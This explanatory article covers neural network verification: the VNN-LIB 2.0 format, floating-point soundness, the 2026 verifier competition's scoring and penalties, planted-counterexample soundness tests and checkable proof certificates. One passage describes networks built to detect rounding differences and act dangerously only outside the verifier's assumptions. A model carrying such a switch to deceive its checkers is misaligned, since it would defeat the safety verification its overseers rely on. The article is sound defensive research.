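The file format also limits which properties engineers can write. VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output, so benchmark proposers built more complicated requirements into the network itself. In ml4acopf, for example, a second part of the network calculates by how much the prediction violates the power grid's constraints, because the format has no sines or cosines. The NN4Sys benchmark replaces a database index's tree of small networks with one larger network trained for the purpose.

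Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then no longer the one in use. A mistake in the added layers could also change the verdict, and nobody could find that mistake by reading the property file.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which they published in May 2026, lets a query declare several networks and compare any of their inputs and outputs. The two-action controller can illustrate this. A sensible requirement is that the turn score's lead over the go score never shrinks as the obstacle gets closer. This compares the controller's answers at two distances, so the query needs the same network twice. After a line that gives the version, it would read:

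```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input X1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y1 float32 [2]))
(declare-network far (equal-to near)
  (declare-input X2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y2 float32 [2]))

; X1 is at most X2, and both lie between 0 and 1
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1[0]) (<= X1[0] X2[0]) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
; turn leads go by less at the shorter distance
(assert (< (- Y1[1] Y1[0]) (- Y2[1] Y2[0])))
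```

Output 0 is the go score and output 1 is the turn score. The lead is 0.9 − 3d for distances d up to 0.25 and 0.4 − d beyond that. The lead always grows as d shrinks, so the answer is unsat and the property holds.

Writing this property didn't require anyone to decide where "near" ends. It can't replace property B, though, because a controller that always drives forward with the same two scores would also pass.

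Katz and colleagues had already tried a property of this kind in 2017. They placed two copies of a network side by side and required that any two inputs within a distance δ give scores within ε of each other. This covers the whole input space instead of a few chosen points, but someone still has to choose δ and ε. Two copies also have twice as many ReLU units, and the researchers could prove the property only for small networks. In the new format, "equal-to" marks two declarations as the same network, so a solver can share bounds between them. Solvers could not do this when proposers merged the copies into one file.

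The new format also allows products of variables, which helps with regions based on physics. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. An engineer can now define the dangerous region as every gap shorter than this, instead of enclosing the curved region in a box that also contains harmless situations.

Every benchmark on the competition's main track came with a version in the new format, and four benchmarks on the extended track used it exclusively. Two of those four involve ACAS Xu:

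| Benchmark | Hold | Violated | Tools that decided all 50 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 | 50 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 | 4 | α,β-CROWN |

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of either benchmark when they published the results. The first benchmark's name suggests that a score must only rise, or only fall, as some input increases. A strict version of that rule fails if the score dips even slightly anywhere in the region, as it often does in trained networks. Without the exact requirement, 50 violations out of 50 could mean that the networks are faulty or that the lookup table itself doesn't follow the rule.

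The second name suggests a comparison between networks with the same structure, for which the format has the keyword "isomorphic-to". If so, a pass shows that two networks agree closely enough, which would be useful after retraining or compression. It doesn't show that either network is safe, since both could drive into the obstacle in the same way.

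## Whether a reported verdict can be believed

The verifier's answer may be wrong even when the property is well chosen. Anyone can check a verdict of "violated" by running the counterexample through the controller, but a verdict of "holds" usually comes without evidence that a user could check, so believing it means trusting the verifier's method, code and arithmetic.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

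The soundness proofs for verifiers treat a controller as a function on real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round the result of every operation. Rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the controller's own behaviour.

Katz and colleagues accepted rounding in Reluplex for speed. Satisfiability solvers typically use exact arithmetic, but it is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of steps. Reluplex instead monitored its rounding errors. After every 5,000 steps, it put its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded one millionth, it rebuilt its working equations from the original ones. Most runs needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say that this safeguard increases confidence but does not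 guarantee soundness, which they left as a future goal.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) show that the gap matters in practice by developing techniques that efficiently find inputs proving two verifiers unsound. They add that users who need sound results have few options, especially if they run their networks on accelerated implementations.

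A verifier can allow for its own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its bounds are then certain to contain the exact output, but the deployed controller doesn't compute the exact output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes "theoretical soundness", where the bounds contain the exact output, from "practical soundness", where they contain the output of the deployed network. It proves that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants.

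The two-action controller illustrates this. Property B requires turn to beat go, and it holds for distances from 0 to 0.39995. At the upper end, go scores 0.5 and turn scores 0.50005. Suppose an engineer converts the verified controller to a common 16-bit format to save memory. In this format, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart. The constant 0.9 in the turn score becomes 0.8999, and the sensor reading of 0.39995 becomes 0.3999, so turn scores exactly 0.5. The controller chooses go in a tie, so the vehicle drives forward at a distance where it was proved to turn. In the more usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.00000006 apart, and the vehicle turns.

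The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A network could use this difference as a switch, behaving safely with the order the verifier assumes and dangerously with the order used on the machine. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect and exploit such features of their environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation.

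Those networks were designed to deceive a verifier. In an ordinary controller, rounding matters mainly when two scores almost tie, and an engineer can reduce the risk by requiring a margin. If property B covered distances only up to 0.35, turn would win by at least 0.05, far more than the rounding errors in this small controller. A margin protects much less against a network from someone untrustworthy, because a switch like the one above can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large change in the scores.

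### Points and the burden of proof

The yearly verifier competition discourages guessing through its scoring. Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, a correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided one earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the organisers detect every mistake, but they generally don't know the correct answers in advance. As in 2025, a tool that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input. The organisers run that input through the network themselves, ignore any outputs the tool supplied, and accept the violation only if the input is a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a verdict of "holds" earns 10 points whether or not it is true.

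On the ViT benchmark of image classifiers, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Because scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark, α,β-CROWN received 61.5 out of 100.

ACT's answers may all be correct, but this benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false ones. Its proposers warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, because the known counterexamples were filtered out. In 2023, Marabou's developers reported that every property in this benchmark held. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that this result later proved unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT compares its bounds with the outputs of sampled inputs to detect errors in its own code, but it still received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

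The organisers penalise missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts, so a penalised verdict may still be correct. Agate, the unfinished tool, received 955 of the 1,135 penalties on the main track. Its developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission. Many of Agate's "violated" verdicts may therefore have been correct even though the counterexamples it submitted were invalid.

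### Counterexamples close to the boundary

A valid counterexample can also fail the organisers' check if their software rounds differently from the verifier. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed a constraint by no more than a fixed tolerance. But a property that holds exactly may fail once its constraints are relaxed. In principle, one tool could prove the original property, another could return a counterexample to the relaxed one, and both would count as correct.

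Property B on the region from 0 to 0.39995 is such a case. The table shows how the organisers would judge three possible answers, assuming the earlier tolerance was 0.0001 on every constraint.

| Distance returned | Why it is not an exact counterexample | Earlier rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | Turn wins by 0.01 | Invalid | Invalid |
| 0.39995 | Turn wins by 0.00005 | Valid | Valid within tolerance |
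| 0.4 | It lies 0.00005 outside the region | Valid | Invalid |

In 2026, the input had to lie exactly in the region. The organisers then ran the network on a processor with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compared the outputs with the unsafe region. If the outputs lay exactly in the unsafe region, the violation counted as correct and could be used to penalise tools that had answered "holds". If they missed it by at most 0.0001, the tool still received its 10 points, but its answer could not be used to penalise others.

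Two opposite answers can therefore still earn full points, but only an exact counterexample can now overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that their reference run is rounded, so a borderline case, such as the 16-bit controller's exact tie at 0.39995, might come out differently in other software. An engineer should treat a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance as a warning that the safety margin may be smaller than the machine's rounding errors.

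### The evidence behind "holds"

The competition records every proof as "unsat", but the evidence differs from tool to tool. The counts below are for the main track.

| Tool | Basis for "holds" | Credited "holds" verdicts | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Bounds computed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bounds and exact methods | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Bounds, with allowance for rounding on ordinary processors | 1,586 | 0 |
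| NNV | Reachable sets, or in some cases possibly statistics | 1,028 | 0 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 204 | 2 |

PyRAT's developers make the strongest claim about arithmetic. In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, they said the tool maintained floating-point soundness, and it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors, but the tool ran on a machine that also had a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all of its 2026 verdicts.

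NNV's developers also describe a method for large networks based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to calculate a range that should contain a new output with a chosen probability. Like other sampling methods, it can't rule out a rare counterexample. The published counts don't separate these statistical verdicts from NNV's proofs. On one image benchmark, NNV was credited with 80 "holds" verdicts and PyRAT with 75. If some of NNV's were statistical, these counts don't show which tool proved more.

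SobolBox earns points for its "holds" verdicts unless another tool refutes them, even though its developer acknowledges that these verdicts are unsound. On the image-generation benchmark, it received credit for nine properties that hold, although no other tool proved more than eight. It also received two penalties there, and lost more points from them than it gained from all its correct answers.

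Claude Code, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the verifier Vibecheck, which decided 3,108 instances on the main track without a penalty. For 1,161 of them it supplied a counterexample, which the organisers could check without knowing anything about the code. The other 1,947 verdicts were "holds", and for these the absence of penalties shows only that no other tool exposed a mistake. The same is true of hand-written verifiers, which have had serious bugs too.

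### Tests with hidden counterexamples

To find such bugs, Zhou and colleagues built networks with known counterexamples that verifiers would have difficulty finding. Most verifiers search for counterexamples before they attempt a proof, so a useful test needs one that this search misses. If the verifier then reports "holds", its proof must contain an error.

For each test, Zhou and colleagues chose a small box of inputs and planted a counterexample near its edge. They trained the network to give the wrong answer at that point and the right answer elsewhere in the box. During training, an attack repeatedly searched the box for other mistakes so that the network could learn to avoid them. Correcting nearby mistakes tends to remove the planted one too. To keep the training stable, they aimed for the wrong answer to win by only a small margin and reused the attack's results from the previous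 300 rounds.

They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, along with a second set of attacks. The attacks failed to find 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the average distance from a planted counterexample to a correctly classified input was 0.0003 and 0.0007, while the boxes extended 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction. The tests also included boxes without a planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that every property was false.

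Three well-known verifiers gave false proofs. When splitting on hidden units, two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each reported "holds" for all ten properties with hidden counterexamples on two networks with average pooling. An average pooling layer replaces each block of neighbouring values with its average. Both tools relied on the auto_LiRPA library, whose code was correct only if the blocks never overlapped or left gaps. These networks did not meet that condition, and the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

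Agreement between tools is weaker evidence if they share code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use auto_LiRPA, so an error in that library could have led both to report a proof of the same false property. SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant, also uses auto_LiRPA.

The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 properties across three networks, one with a smooth activation function and two with transformer layers. Its developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with the optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs in these tests, though neither supported the transformer networks.

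The 2026 competition included a benchmark inspired by this work, with 60 properties on two networks. Some of the properties have hidden counterexamples.

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Penalties | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 46 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
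| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 25 |

The published counts combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples, so the eight penalties for NeuralSAT and the one for α,β-CROWN, whose own team proposed the benchmark, could be for either. A tool can also avoid penalties without passing a hard test. CORA left 46 properties undecided, so it could not have given a false proof of them. When α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found a hidden counterexample, they didn't need to attempt a proof, so those cases show that their searches are good but don't test their bounds.

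Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using known answers as ground truth in future competitions. That would let organisers penalise a false proof even if no entrant found the counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

Tests can expose a faulty verifier, but they can't show that a particular verdict is right. To support a verdict, the verifier could produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. The checker doesn't need to search for a proof, so it can be much smaller and simpler than the verifier.

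Property B on the region from 0 to 0.39995 has a short certificate, which splits the problem according to whether the second hidden unit is off or on:

- **Unit off:** d is at most 0.25. The go score is 2d and the turn score is 0.9 − d, so a counterexample needs 3d ≥ 0.9. Multiplying d ≤ 0.25 by 3 gives 3d ≤ 0.75, which contradicts this.
- **Unit on:** the go score is 0.5, so a counterexample needs d ≥ 0.4. The region requires d ≤ 0.39995, which contradicts this.

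The certificate needs to record only the split and the multipliers, 3 for the limit of 0.25 and 1 for the limit of 0.39995. The checker confirms that the two branches cover every case, combines the inequalities, and verifies that each result is impossible. It can do this in exact arithmetic even if the verifier used rounded numbers. If rounding has made a multiplier wrong, the check fails and the property is again undecided.

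For larger networks, certificates can become very long. Each split adds a branch, so a certificate for a Reluplex search with 37,000 splits would need roughly as many contradictions, each with its own list of multipliers. The verifier has to store all of this during its search, and the checker has to repeat the arithmetic exactly. Some long certificates are probably unavoidable. Finding a counterexample is NP-complete, so short certificates for every property that holds would imply that NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

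Katz and colleagues proposed externally checkable proofs in 2017, and a group including Katz and Barrett published a method for producing them in 2022. NeuralSAT's developers later published work on generating and checking them. Zhou and colleagues point out that proof-producing verifiers are tied to a particular base verifier, so they can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal. Under such a rule, SobolBox would get no credit for its "holds" verdicts in their present form, and ACT's 200 verdicts on ViT would count only if its proofs passed the check.

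The checker can confirm only the query it receives. If an engineer has swapped the safe and unsafe outputs in that query, the certificate may be a valid proof of the wrong property. The certificate also applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic. The certificate above is correct, but the 16-bit version of the controller still drives forward at 0.39995.
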